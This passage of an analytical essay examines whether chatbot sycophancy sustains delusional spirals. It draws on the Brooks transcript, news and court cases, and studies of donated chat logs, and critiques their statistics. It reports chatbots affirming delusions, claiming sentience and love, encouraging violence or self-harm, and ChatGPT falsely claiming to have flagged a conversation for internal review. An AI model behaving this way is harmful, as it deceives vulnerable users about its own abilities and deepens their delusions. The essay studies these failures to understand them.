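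The high shares show alarming behaviour by the chatbot, but they also make a loop harder to detect. When a behaviour appears in nearly every reply, it has little room to become more frequent or to cluster, which is known as the ceiling problem.

A high overall rate limits how much the rate can grow during a conversation. If the overall rate is 85%, the largest possible rise between two equal halves of the conversation is from 70% to 100%. If it is 95%, the largest is from 90% to 100%. With 100 messages in each half, a rise from 83% to 87% would be indistinguishable from chance variation, which alone moves the difference between the halves by about five percentage points.

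Clustering suffers in a similar way. At an overall rate of 85%, the rate just after a failure can be at most 15 points higher than the overall rate. Nearly all the information is in what happens after a sober reply, and sober replies are rare. Imagine two chatbots that both fail in 85% of their replies:

- **No loop.** The first fails 85% of the time whatever came before. In 200 consecutive replies, its failures form about 25 separate runs.
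- **A strong loop.** The second fails 95% of the time after a failure and only 28% of the time after a sober reply. Its failures form only eight or nine runs.

So the test can still work at an 85% rate if the researcher has consecutive messages and looks at their order. At 98% it is more or less hopeless, because two hundred replies would include only about four sober ones, too few to estimate how a chatbot behaves after a sober reply. Adler's published shares are totals for the whole sample, and these two chatbots would produce the same total. His figures therefore show how common the behaviour was, but not whether it depended on conversation length or came in clusters.

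A graded score would partly avoid the ceiling. The yes-or-no label "affirms uniqueness" might apply both to a reply that calls an idea interesting and to one that calls its inventor the saviour of the world. A graded score would separate the two, and could keep rising long after the label had reached its limit. Starting at the first message, before the behaviour has become nearly constant, would also help. Researchers could do both with the Brooks transcript.

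### What ChatGPT did once Brooks stopped believing

Adler also found that, near the end of the transcript, ChatGPT told Brooks it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review ...". Brooks had by then realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, and he wanted it to report itself. When he asked for proof, it said that his words had automatically triggered a critical flag. It later claimed that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session", as Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

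None of this was true. ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation. Its claims were so insistent that Adler, who knew how those systems worked, asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

This episode is a small natural experiment on whether the original story would persist after Brooks stopped believing in the discovery. If a loop had been sustaining the story regardless of what he believed, we would expect ChatGPT to keep defending the mathematics. Landymore describes it as still trying to convince Brooks that the ideas were valid when he demanded the report. But it then agreed to the demand and went along with his new view of what had happened, so it was still telling him what he seemed to want to hear.

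That looks more like a standing tendency to agree than like a loop that sustains one particular delusion. A more general loop is still possible, because a million words in which an assistant claims extraordinary powers might make it more likely to claim another. The false reports may also have depended on earlier outputs, since ChatGPT invented the internal flag and then built on it in later replies. But Brooks kept pressing the same point, so the transcript would look much the same if ChatGPT had made up each falsehood independently.

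Adler recommends that chatbots nudge users to end long sessions and start fresh ones to prevent relapses. The contrast between the two Gemini answers gives this some support. But Brooks already had doubts when he opened his fresh chat, and a user who still believed the theory might have brought all of it into the new chat.

### Torres, Soelberg and the claims in court

Hill's *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (New York Times, June 2025) describes Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York who came to believe that he was living in a simulation. He asked ChatGPT whether he could fly if he jumped off a 19-storey building and fully believed that he could, and it told him that he would not fall. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* also describes this exchange.

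According to the latter account, the delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions. But in Hill's report, when Torres accused ChatGPT of lying, it said it had manipulated him and had done the same to other people. He came away believing he was in contact with a sentient AI and had a mission to protect its morality.

As with Brooks, the replies changed direction when the user did. The chatbot gave up its first story as soon as Torres attacked it, but the confession that followed was no less dramatic. The earlier replies may have set that tone, or Torres may have supplied it with each accusation, and the few published exchanges aren't enough to tell which. They also can't be used to estimate how often anything happened, because Hill selected them as the most striking parts of a very long transcript.

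The published material on Stein-Erik Soelberg is even more selective. Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. In *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich*, The Wall Street Journal reconstructed his exchanges with ChatGPT, largely from videos he had posted online. In these, ChatGPT supported his belief that his mother was part of a conspiracy against him. Soelberg chose what to film, and a man who believes that a chatbot is confirming his suspicions will film the replies that confirm them. Even if the videos contained almost no sober replies, we could infer very little from that about how often ChatGPT failed.

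The Journal reported that Soelberg had switched on ChatGPT's memory, so starting a new chat would not have fully cleared the earlier context. It also reported that he had a long history of mental instability. Stable differences between users, such as this one, can be mistaken for a loop when one looks only at the conversation.

Lawsuits add more cases of apparent persistence. In a lawsuit covered by Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), Michael Lines alleges that weeks of exchanges led him to believe first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God. According to the report, the logs showed that ChatGPT persisted even after he said he was worried that he was delusional. He nearly died in a suicide attempt. When he returned to ChatGPT a few days after waking in hospital, it allegedly tried to draw him back in.

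If the allegation is accurate, the behaviour resumed after a real interruption, which is stronger evidence than a long run of endorsements. Whether it points to a loop depends on what Lines wrote when he returned, whether he reopened the old chat, and whether memory was on. Lawyers write a complaint to win a case, so they have no reason to quote the replies in which the chatbot behaved well.

### A search through 96,000 shared chats

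In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal looked for cases in transcripts rather than starting with people who had come to harm. For *‘I Feel Like I’m Going Crazy’: ChatGPT Fuels Delusional Spirals*, Sam Schechner and Sam Kessler searched about 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones, and identified dozens with delusional characteristics. In one, a gas station worker developing a theory of physics told ChatGPT that he felt he was going crazy. ChatGPT replied that feeling crazy didn't mean he was, and that great ideas had often come from people outside universities.

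Users did not have to sue or contact a reporter to be included in this collection, so it is better evidence that such conversations also occur without a public tragedy. But it has a different selection bias, because people publish chats they are proud of or want others to see. This must favour users who think they have discovered something, and it probably leaves out many who were frightened or ashamed.

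Delusional content turned up in a large part of the long chats, but this does not show that it depends on chat length, because the reporters picked those chats for their length and did not review short ones in the same way. They also counted conversations, not messages. A researcher could apply the shuffle test to these transcripts after labelling every reply. Something closer to this became possible later, when 19 users donated their logs to researchers.

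### A patient with several risk factors

*You're Not Crazy*, a case report by Pierre and colleagues, includes a clinical examination, which newspaper cases usually lack. It describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who developed the delusion that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors were able to read her chat logs, in which the chatbot reassured her, "You're not crazy."

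The chatbot had been more cautious at first, warning her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. After she persisted, it told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging. The replies did get worse within this conversation, but the change followed her insistence, so the chatbot could have been responding to her at each step without any influence from its own previous replies.

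Several other things could have contributed to her illness. She was taking prescription stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and had gone without sleep. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes what appears to be the same patient and adds that she had lost her brother three years earlier. According to the same article, she had also worked on large language models, so technical knowledge of how they produce text was not enough to protect her.

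Her delusions resolved after treatment in hospital with antipsychotic medication but returned three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants, and she was still using chatbots intensively. Any of these, or a combination, might explain the relapse. This case has the most complete information of any in the group, but it isn't enough to separate the chatbot's contribution from that of the drugs. The case does show that the chatbot was involved, which Pierre and colleagues consider a reason to ask patients about chatbot use.

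It is unclear how typical she is. Columbia Magazine reports that dozens of cases have been in the news, and that researchers suspect these involve people who were already close to serious illness. If the researchers are right, much of the escalation in the published transcripts may have come from the users' illnesses.

### What users remember afterwards

Interviews can cover what a transcript leaves out, such as whether someone slept, whom they told and what changed their mind. Starting in November 2025, researchers interviewed nine people from an online community for those who had been through such spirals. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

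Users' memories are poor evidence for the four signatures. A user can say that the chatbot kept agreeing, and perhaps that this got worse, but cannot give its failure rate at the fiftieth message or tell whether one reply shaped the next. Someone who has come to see the experience as a spiral will also tend to remember it as one, with a beginning, an escalation and an escape. Interviews are more useful for studying the loop through the user, because only the user can report that a particular reply strengthened his conviction, though he makes that judgement months later, about a state of mind he no longer trusts.

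Recruiting participants from support groups can also bias a sample. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man named James still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the New York Times article about Brooks. A few paragraphs in, he recognised what had happened to him. He contacted a support group mentioned in the article, which Brooks had helped to found, and both men are now moderators there. A researcher who recruits from a group like this will meet people who joined because their experience resembled the Brooks case. Their accounts will agree with his more often than those of users in general would, so their agreement is weak evidence that spirals usually take that form.

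## Length and clustering in the logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and used a language model to label every message from the users and the chatbots. Logs like these are enough to test for length dependence and clustering. The paper's two main analyses come close to such tests, but neither compares failure rates early and late in a chat or adjusts for each user's baseline.

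### Nineteen logs of very unequal size

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey that let volunteers describe their experience and upload their logs. They advertised it through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from chatbots, which removed identifying details before sharing them. The group had received 350 cases by the time Futurism reported on the research, so the 19 logs come from a small fraction of the known cases.

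Journalists referred some participants to the researchers, and some had already appeared in prominent press stories, so the sample isn't independent of the newspaper cases. The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, were hard to parse (such as image files), or showed no evidence of delusions.

The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it was GPT-4o in 81.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 11.8%. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067. Conversations of 14 messages or fewer make up at most about 9% of all messages, so any rate per message mostly reflects longer conversations.

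One user's log has 121,415 messages, which is 31% of the total, and the two largest logs together have 48%. Five users contributed a single conversation each, together less than 1% of the messages. Moore and colleagues weight users equally when they report how common a behaviour was, so someone who shared 125 messages counts as much as someone who shared 121,415. They pool all the messages when they look at which behaviours occur together, so two users supply nearly half of the data for that analysis.

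Nine logs featured pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine featured discussions of AI sentience. The researchers noticed two groups among the users who discussed sentience. Some had a platonic bond with the chatbot and discovered fantastical technologies with it, while others had a romantic relationship with it.

Several of these histories began with ordinary requests. One user asked for career advice, moved on to spirituality and romance, and eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love after it wrote love letters. These summaries describe an escalation, but the subject also changed, and a request for career advice gives a chatbot no reason to declare love.

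### How reliable the labels are

After reading the logs, the researchers wrote 53 candidate codes, each describing something a message might do, and refined them to 28. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, romantic and platonic attachment, the user's mental health, and suicide or violence. One code applies when the chatbot affirms an impossible or extremely implausible belief and appears to mean it.

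Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored how well each code fitted each message on a scale from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes, and 9 for codes about self-harm and violence and for a few others.

The researchers checked these labels on 560 messages, with 10 that the model had flagged and 10 chosen at random for each code. Three of the researchers rated each message without seeing the model's label. Agreement between the model and the majority of the raters was .566 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters agreed with each other only slightly better, at .613 on a similar measure, so part of the disagreement arises because the codes are hard to apply.

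Kappa doesn't show whether the model flags too many messages or too few. The model flagged 49 of the 280 randomly chosen messages, and the raters confirmed 19 of those, a precision of .388. Across all 280, the raters found a match in only 25. The model flagged about twice as many messages as the raters did, so many of the published rates are probably too high.

The errors vary a lot by code:

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged over users | Flagged messages that the raters confirmed |
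|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for grand significance is the least reliable. If the raters would reject flagged messages at the same rate throughout the logs, the true share would be nearer 12% than 37.5%. But 12% is also uncertain, because the correction is based on only 13 messages and the raters barely agreed on this code (kappa .167). The length and clustering results rely mainly on the codes for sentience and romance, whose labels are much more reliable.

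Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot did so in 29% of its messages. The chatbot's rate is low enough to avoid the ceiling problem in Adler's figures for the Brooks transcript.

### Sycophancy, violence and two sets of figures

The preprint gives conflicting figures for some of its most quoted results. Its introduction reports that more than 80% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, while its chart of code categories gives more than 70%. The text reports in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot and in another that 15 did. The counts support 15 as the number of users with at least five such messages. Moore and colleagues' summary, which cites the version in the FAccT conference proceedings, gives more than 70% for sycophancy and 15 users for romantic interest.

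The conflicting figures on violence matter more. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases according to one passage of the preprint, but in 33.3% according to its chart and the summary. In the chart, the chatbot *discouraged* violence in 16.7% of cases, so the passage probably reports that figure by mistake.

Even the better-supported figure of 33.3% is weak evidence about users in general, because it comes from 82 violent messages and only two users wrote more than four of them. Two of the researchers verified all 82 by hand, but they did not check the chatbot's replies as fully. In the validation sample, the raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies that the model had flagged for facilitating violence. Moore told Futurism that such exchanges were "edge cases" in the group, though he found the failures obviously concerning.

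Users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. These findings are alarming, but they don't provide evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because they describe how the chatbot responded to one kind of message.

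### Romantic messages and longer conversations

For the relation between behaviour and length, Moore and colleagues took each message and counted how many more followed it in the same conversation. They then fitted a regression for each code:

$$\log(\text{remaining}_t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{code present at } t\} + \beta_2\,\text{frac}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\text{frac}_t$ is the fraction of the conversation completed at message $t$. Because the outcome is a logarithm, $e^{\beta_1}$ is the ratio of the number of messages remaining after a message with the code to the number remaining after a message without it, at the same relative position.

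This ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot. For chatbot messages that claimed sentience, the paper says the conversation lasted "more than 50% as long", which presumably means more than 50% longer.

The regression predicts length from the behaviour, so it doesn't show length dependence. The abstract says that safeguards "may degrade in multi-turn settings", which would be length dependence, but the regression can't confirm it.

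At a given relative position, the number of messages remaining is a fixed share of a conversation's total length. Halfway through, for example, it is half. So a ratio above 2 means, in effect, that romantic messages are found in conversations about twice as long as those in which other messages are found. It doesn't really measure what happens after the coded message. Romantic messages could appear in the first ten messages or the last ten, or be spread evenly throughout.

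Suppose a user has one romantic conversation of 400 messages for every four practical conversations of 100 messages each. The chatbot expresses romantic interest in 30% of its messages throughout the romantic conversation and in 2% throughout the others. The regression would give a ratio of about 2.1, even though the rate is constant within each conversation and romantic messages don't make the user stay longer.

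Real romantic messages might well keep people talking. A chatbot's declaration of love gives a lonely user a reason to stay, and in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* Moore says that chatbots tend to extend conversations. But long conversations might also create the intimacy in which such declarations occur, or people who want a romance with a chatbot might talk to it for longer. The abstract allows for causation in both directions, whereas the conclusion says that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, which the regression cannot show.

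The distinction affects the paper's recommendation that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic attachment or misrepresent their sentience. If those messages prolong conversations, removing them would shorten the conversations. If some users want long romantic conversations anyway, the change would remove a false claim but might not shorten the conversations much. Either way, there are good reasons for a chatbot not to claim that it loves people.

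When the researchers calculated the error bars, they accounted for the similarity between messages from the same user. That adjustment makes the estimate less certain, but it doesn't remove differences between users from the estimate, as a separate baseline for each user would.

The published counts allow a rough comparison between users with large and small logs. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of their messages when averaged over users, and in about 30% when all messages are pooled, which gives the largest logs more weight. So on the whole, the people who chatted most didn't receive endorsements at a noticeably higher rate. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages when averaged over users but in more than a fifth when pooled, so these messages must have been concentrated in some of the largest logs. Neither comparison shows whether the rates rose within a conversation,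 since a user can accumulate a huge log from hundreds of short chats.

The order of the conversations is weak evidence against a slow build-up from one chat to the next. In 12 of the 14 logs with more than one conversation, the longest came in the first half of the user's history, and in four of them it came within the first 6%. A loop that carried over between chats might make later ones longer. However, a user can return to one early conversation for months, and a long conversation is not necessarily delusional.

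A shuffle test on the same labels would show whether endorsements became more frequent within conversations. The 4,761 conversations would provide ample data on early messages, but only a few, from a handful of people, would reach message 1,000.

### What follows a declaration of love

To measure which behaviours occur close together, the researchers took every message with a given code and looked at the next three messages. If another code appeared at least once in those three, they counted a success. They compared the success rate with a baseline, which is the chance of finding the second code in three messages if it occurred independently at its overall rate $p$:

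$$1-(1-p)^3$$

They also added a weak prior, equivalent to two observations, which pulls the estimates for very rare pairs of codes towards the baseline but hardly affects the estimates for common pairs.

According to the paper, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. These can't be ratios of probabilities. The model flagged 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic, which is at least 11.5% of all messages, even counting the users' messages. The baseline chance of a romantic chatbot message within three messages is therefore at least 31%, and 7.4 times that is more than 100%.

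The chart's caption calls the figures odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they grow much faster than the chance when the chance is already high. Calculated from the published counts, the chance of chatbot romance rises from a little over 50% at baseline to nearly 90% after a user's romantic message, and the chance of sentience claims rises from a little under 60% to about 85%. These are still clear associations, but both probabilities less than double.

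Differences between users could produce ratios of this size even if no message affected another. For example, a quarter of all messages might come from romantic relationships with a chatbot, in which the chatbot expresses romantic interest in 80% of its messages and the user in 50% of theirs. In the remaining conversations, the shares might be 2% for the chatbot and 1.5% for the user. Messages within each group are independent of one another in this example, and the invented rates give overall shares close to the real ones.

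More than nine in ten of the users' romantic messages then come from the romantic relationships. Two of the three messages that follow each of these are from the chatbot, and at least one of those two is almost always romantic. When messages are pooled across all users, the chance that the chatbot sends a romantic message within three messages of a user's romantic message is 88%, compared with a baseline of 52%. The odds ratio is 7.1, nearly the same as the published 7.4. Since a single user supplied 31% of the real messages, one very large romantic log might be enough to produce this effect.

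The paper argues that the independence assumption probably makes its baseline too high, so that the true association is stronger than the one reported. This is right, but it concerns how often the codes appear together, not why. The paper still compares romantic messages with the whole collection, when it should compare them with other messages by the same user, or better still, in the same conversation.

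The codes also overlap by definition. The codebook counts "I love you" from a chatbot as a claim of sentience because the chatbot attributes an emotion to itself, and the same words express romantic interest. If a user writes "I love you" and the chatbot answers "I love you too", that reply raises both ratios. The ratio of 3.9 may therefore add little evidence beyond the ratio of 7.4.

A similar problem affects the finding that the chatbot is 2.3 times as likely to misrepresent its sentience when users treat it as a person. The code for treating it as a person includes any question that assumes it has feelings. A question like "Why do you feel angry?" is given this code and also invites an answer that counts as a sentience claim.

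One published ratio shows the opposite pattern. After a user's romantic message, the odds that the user endorses a delusion within three messages are only 0.4 times the baseline. This may result from the formula rather than from romance displacing delusion. The next three messages usually include only one from the user, but the published baselines seem to assume three. If a code appears in 15% of user messages, the probability that it appears at least once is 39% in three user messages and 15% in one. That difference alone would produce an odds ratio of about 0.3 if romance and delusion were unrelated. The mismatch is smaller for the chatbot's codes, since two of the next three messages usually come from the chatbot, but it still makes those ratios too low.

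The users' romantic messages very likely influenced the chatbot's directly, but a loop through the user also requires the chatbot's messages to influence the user's. Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to logs from the same project to estimate the influence in both directions.

A window of three messages is also too short to show whether the association fades with distance. If it came from stable differences between conversations, it would be just as strong fifty messages later. Researchers could use the labels to check this, preferably one user at a time.

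### Missing users, missing branches and hidden text

The study has no comparison group of people who had long conversations with the same models and came to no harm, so it can't show whether chatbots endorsed delusions or claimed sentience unusually often in these 19 cases. Moore and colleagues say that their codes also capture behaviour that occurs outside delusional conversations, and that the inventory describes their participants and isn't a way to identify delusional chats.

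Excluding logs without delusions adds to the difficulty. If a chatbot gave a sober answer to a strange idea and the user dropped it, that user would have had little reason to volunteer, and his log might have failed the entry criterion if he had. Without such conversations, it is impossible to measure how often a first endorsement leads to a spiral, and almost any early endorsement in the data appears to be the start of one.

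The logs are also incomplete records of the chats they contain. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which gains a branch whenever the user regenerates a reply or edits an earlier message. The researchers followed only one path through each tree, the one leading to the conversation's current message, or the deepest branch if the file didn't identify that message. If a user disliked a sober reply and regenerated it until the chatbot agreed, the analysis would include only the agreement. A series of mixed replies could then look like an unbroken run of endorsements.

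The discarded branches could be useful. When a user regenerates a reply, the new one usually starts from the same visible history, so the alternatives show how much the chatbot's behaviour varies by chance at that point. If four of five alternatives endorse the delusion, an endorsement was probably likely whichever one the user kept. The kept branch also shows what the user wrote after seeing a particular reply. However, users don't regenerate at random, and probably do it more often when they dislike a reply.

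Finally, the analysis leaves out messages that ChatGPT hid from the user, typically system instructions, tool output and other context. The paper acknowledges that these can influence the visible reply. A conversation that looks like a fresh start may have begun with saved notes about the user's cosmic mission, and an abrupt change in tone might follow a hidden instruction. In either case, a researcher could wrongly attribute the chatbot's behaviour to the visible messages. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead gave models recorded histories, so the researchers knew what each model had received.

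## A statistical model of who influences whom in the donated logs

Mehta and colleagues used logs from the same project, again from 19 users, to estimate how the user's and the chatbot's endorsements influence later endorsements by either one. They regard their results as the first quantitative evidence for the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed.

The paper's model has four pathways. The chatbot's endorsements can influence what the user writes later (belief reinforcement), and the user's endorsements can influence the chatbot (belief mirroring). The user can also influence themselves (belief entrenchment), as can the chatbot (self-consistency maintenance). A loop through the user needs both reinforcement and mirroring, while a loop through the context needs only the chatbot's influence on itself, which the paper concludes was the dominant pathway.

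The preprint has two versions on arXiv. The second reports a refitted model, and the figures below come from that version, except for a few labelled as coming from the first.

### How the model works

The statistical model uses only the order of the messages, who wrote each one, and a yes-or-no label for whether each message endorsed a delusion. A language model assigned these labels, much as in the study by Moore and colleagues.

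Each endorsement adds one unit to a store of influence, and the store fades over time. For each pathway, the store $z$ follows the rule

$$z(t) = e^{-\lambda}\,\bigl(z(t-1) + u(t)\bigr).$$

Here $t$ counts the turns of the speaker whose behaviour the model predicts. The input $u(t)$ is 1 if the influencing speaker has endorsed a delusion since the predicted speaker's last turn, and 0 otherwise. The decay rate $\lambda$ sets how quickly the influence fades. At $\lambda = 0.27$ the store keeps 76% of its content from one turn to the next, and at $\lambda = 1.51$ it keeps 22%. Every conversation starts with empty stores, so the model leaves out anything the chatbot or the user remembers from earlier chats.

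The stores then feed into the log-odds of an endorsement, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the chatbot,

$$\ln\frac{p_C}{1-p_C} = \alpha_C + \beta_{CC}\,z_{CC} + \beta_{HC}\,z_{HC},$$

where $p_C$ is the chance that its next message endorses a delusion, $\alpha_C$ is its baseline, $CC$ is the pathway from chatbot to chatbot, and $HC$ is the pathway from human to chatbot. The equation for the user has the same form. Readers who remember the Hawkes process will recognise a close relative of it, with two kinds of event that can each trigger the other.

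The baselines and the $\beta$ coefficients vary between users, and the fit estimates the mean and spread of each, but all users share the same four decay rates. Two users supplied nearly half of the messages, so these rates probably describe those two users' conversations better than anyone else's.

### Strong, brief and long-lasting influences

The second and third columns below give the paper's estimates for an average user. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, follow from those estimates and the equation for $z$.

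| Pathway | Coefficient $\beta$ | Half-life, in turns | Rise in log-odds on the next turn | Total rise over all later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| User to itself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 |

In this model, an endorsement fades once before it has any effect, and on the pathway from user to chatbot it loses 78% of its strength in that step. A delusional message from the user therefore multiplies the chatbot's odds of endorsing a delusion in its next reply by about 3.5, rather than the nearly 300 that 5.68 would give at full strength. The chatbot's own previous endorsement multiplies those odds by about 2.6, which is not so different.

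The two influences differ much more in how long they last. Three replies later, the user's message adds only 0.06 to the chatbot's log-odds, while the chatbot's own endorsement still adds 0.56.

Mehta and colleagues also emphasise, correctly, that chatbots influence users for longer than users influence chatbots, but both half-lives are shorter than one turn. From the third turn onwards, the chatbot's remaining influence on the user is larger than the user's on the chatbot, and by then both are below 0.1 on the log-odds scale. The model therefore gives no evidence that a chatbot's endorsement influences the user for days, and it couldn't show such an effect if there were one.

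The estimate for the user's influence on the chatbot is also the only one that changed much between versions. In the first version it was 2.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31, so the data were compatible with no influence. In the second version the interval is from 4.35 to 7.01.

The researchers calculated $\beta z$ at every message to see how much influence had built up in the real conversations. The chatbot's earlier endorsements raised its own log-odds by 1.09 on average, which roughly triples the odds. The averages for the other pathways were between 0.24 and 0.39.

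This is the main basis for calling the chatbot's self-influence dominant, but part of the gap is due to how often each party endorsed delusions. Chatbots did so nearly twice as often as users, so more of their influence accumulated. One endorsement by the chatbot adds 4.0 in total to its own later log-odds, and one by the user adds 3.0 to the user's, so the chatbot's self-influence per endorsement was only about a third stronger.

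The chatbot's self-influence also varied widely around its average of 1.09. In the first version, it was below 0.25 in almost half of the messages and above 2 in about a quarter of them, where it multiplied the odds by at least 7.4. The logs evidently contain long stretches with almost no delusional content and other stretches full of it.

### Would the users have spiralled anyway?

Some clinicians doubt that the chatbot contributes much. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. A chatbot may likewise supply the theme of a delusion that would have developed without it. But they think the risk may be different now because a chatbot, unlike a book, can reply and go along with the delusion.

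The second illness of the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother gives some support to the sceptical view. By then her ChatGPT had automatically switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her delusions returned anyway after a period of little sleep, and she also came to believe that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. In *You're Not Crazy*, her doctors write that this episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, so the chatbot's role might be "more coincidental than causal". After reading the logs from the first episode, however, they concluded that the chatbot had clearly helped those delusions to form.

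Hudon and Stip (2025) suggest in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* that chatbots may shape the onset or structure of a psychotic experience by interacting with an existing vulnerability, but they make no causal claim.

Mehta and colleagues also note that to show a chatbot did harm by encouraging a delusion, one would have to know what a different reply would have done. The obvious alternative, contradicting the delusion, often doesn't work.

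They tested the user-driven explanation by fitting a second model without the pathway from chatbot to user. In that model, the chatbot can echo the user, but the user's endorsements depend only on a personal baseline and their own past endorsements. This model fitted worse, with a log-likelihood (a measure of how well a model predicts the data) of −130,192.91, compared with −128,698.67 for the full model. Twice the difference gives a chi-square statistic of 2988 with 3 degrees of freedom, one each for the mean, spread and decay rate of the missing pathway. If the pathway didn't exist and the rest of the model were right, a value above 16.3 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

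So adding the pathway produces a real but small improvement, about 1% in log-likelihood. An average user who hasn't yet endorsed anything has a 5% chance of doing so in the next message. The chance rises to 8% after one endorsement by the chatbot and 11% after a long unbroken run of them. This much influence could matter over thousands of messages, but it would not persuade most people within a few hours.

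The bigger problem is that the second model is a rather weak version of the user-driven explanation, with only a fixed baseline for each user and one kind of memory that fades at a constant rate. A real illness might build up over a week, ease after a night's sleep and return when the person stops taking medication. The chatbot's replies could then help to predict the user's next message even if the user ignored them, as in Granger's example of the hidden series.

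Errors in the labels make this worse. For user messages, about a third of the annotator's flags were wrong (precision 0.67), and it missed a fifth of the real endorsements (recall 0.80). If it misses a delusional message from the user, the chatbot's enthusiastic reply may be the only sign in the data that the user was in a delusional frame of mind.

A hypothetical case illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose that 13% of a user's messages really endorse a delusion, and that 80% of these are followed by another. The chatbot endorses the delusion in 90% of its replies to such messages and in 15% of its replies to the rest, but has no effect on the user. The annotator catches 80% of the user's endorsements and wrongly flags 6% of the user's other messages. After a user message that the annotator labelled sober, it will flag the user's next message 17% of the time if the chatbot's reply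 endorsed the delusion, but only 8% of the time if the reply was sober. The chatbot would therefore appear to double the rate of flagged messages, even though it has no effect on the user. The real model would remove part of this apparent effect, because it also uses the labels on the user's earlier messages, but probably not all of it.

Experiments on ordinary tasks give better evidence that chatbots can change what people believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule while interacting with an AI agent. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule, much as if they had seen only evidence that agreed with their guess. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a highly sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, testing users' understanding before and after. The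 less sycophantic chatbot changed more of their wrong beliefs to correct or neutral ones.

These experiments are strong evidence that chatbots can influence beliefs. But they don't show that chatbots would influence delusions in the same way, since delusions are by definition resistant to evidence.

Even if the user-driven explanation is right about where a delusion comes from, the chatbot may still make it more serious. In the first version of the paper, Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average patient hospitalised with psychotic symptoms. The patients differed from the healthy adults more in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed they were. A man who would have suspected a cosmic mission anyway might have thought about it only now and then, but a chatbot that keeps raising the subject could keep him thinking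 about it for weeks.

Clinical records may show when a patient's sleep, medication or symptoms changed, which is information the donated logs don't contain. López González reports that researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to study the chat logs of patients with mental illness. If symptoms regularly worsened before the chatbot's endorsements increased, that would support the user-driven explanation.

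### Does a run of endorsements keep itself going?

The first version of the paper compares the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion moving. A flywheel keeps turning after the push ends, but it slows down. The paper doesn't work out whether its estimates describe a process that fades or one that can continue indefinitely, but its mean parameters are enough for a rough calculation. The calculation below assumes that the user endorses nothing.

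The chatbot's baseline is $\alpha_C = -2.57$, which corresponds to a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. After one endorsement of its own, the log-odds rise to

$$-2.57 + 1.25 \times e^{-0.27} \approx -1.62,$$

or a chance of 17%. If the chatbot goes on endorsing the delusion in every reply, each reply adds one unit to the store while 24% of the total fades. The store levels off at 3.23 units, and the log-odds reach

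$$-2.57 + 1.25 \times 3.23 \approx 1.46,$$

which is a chance of 81%.

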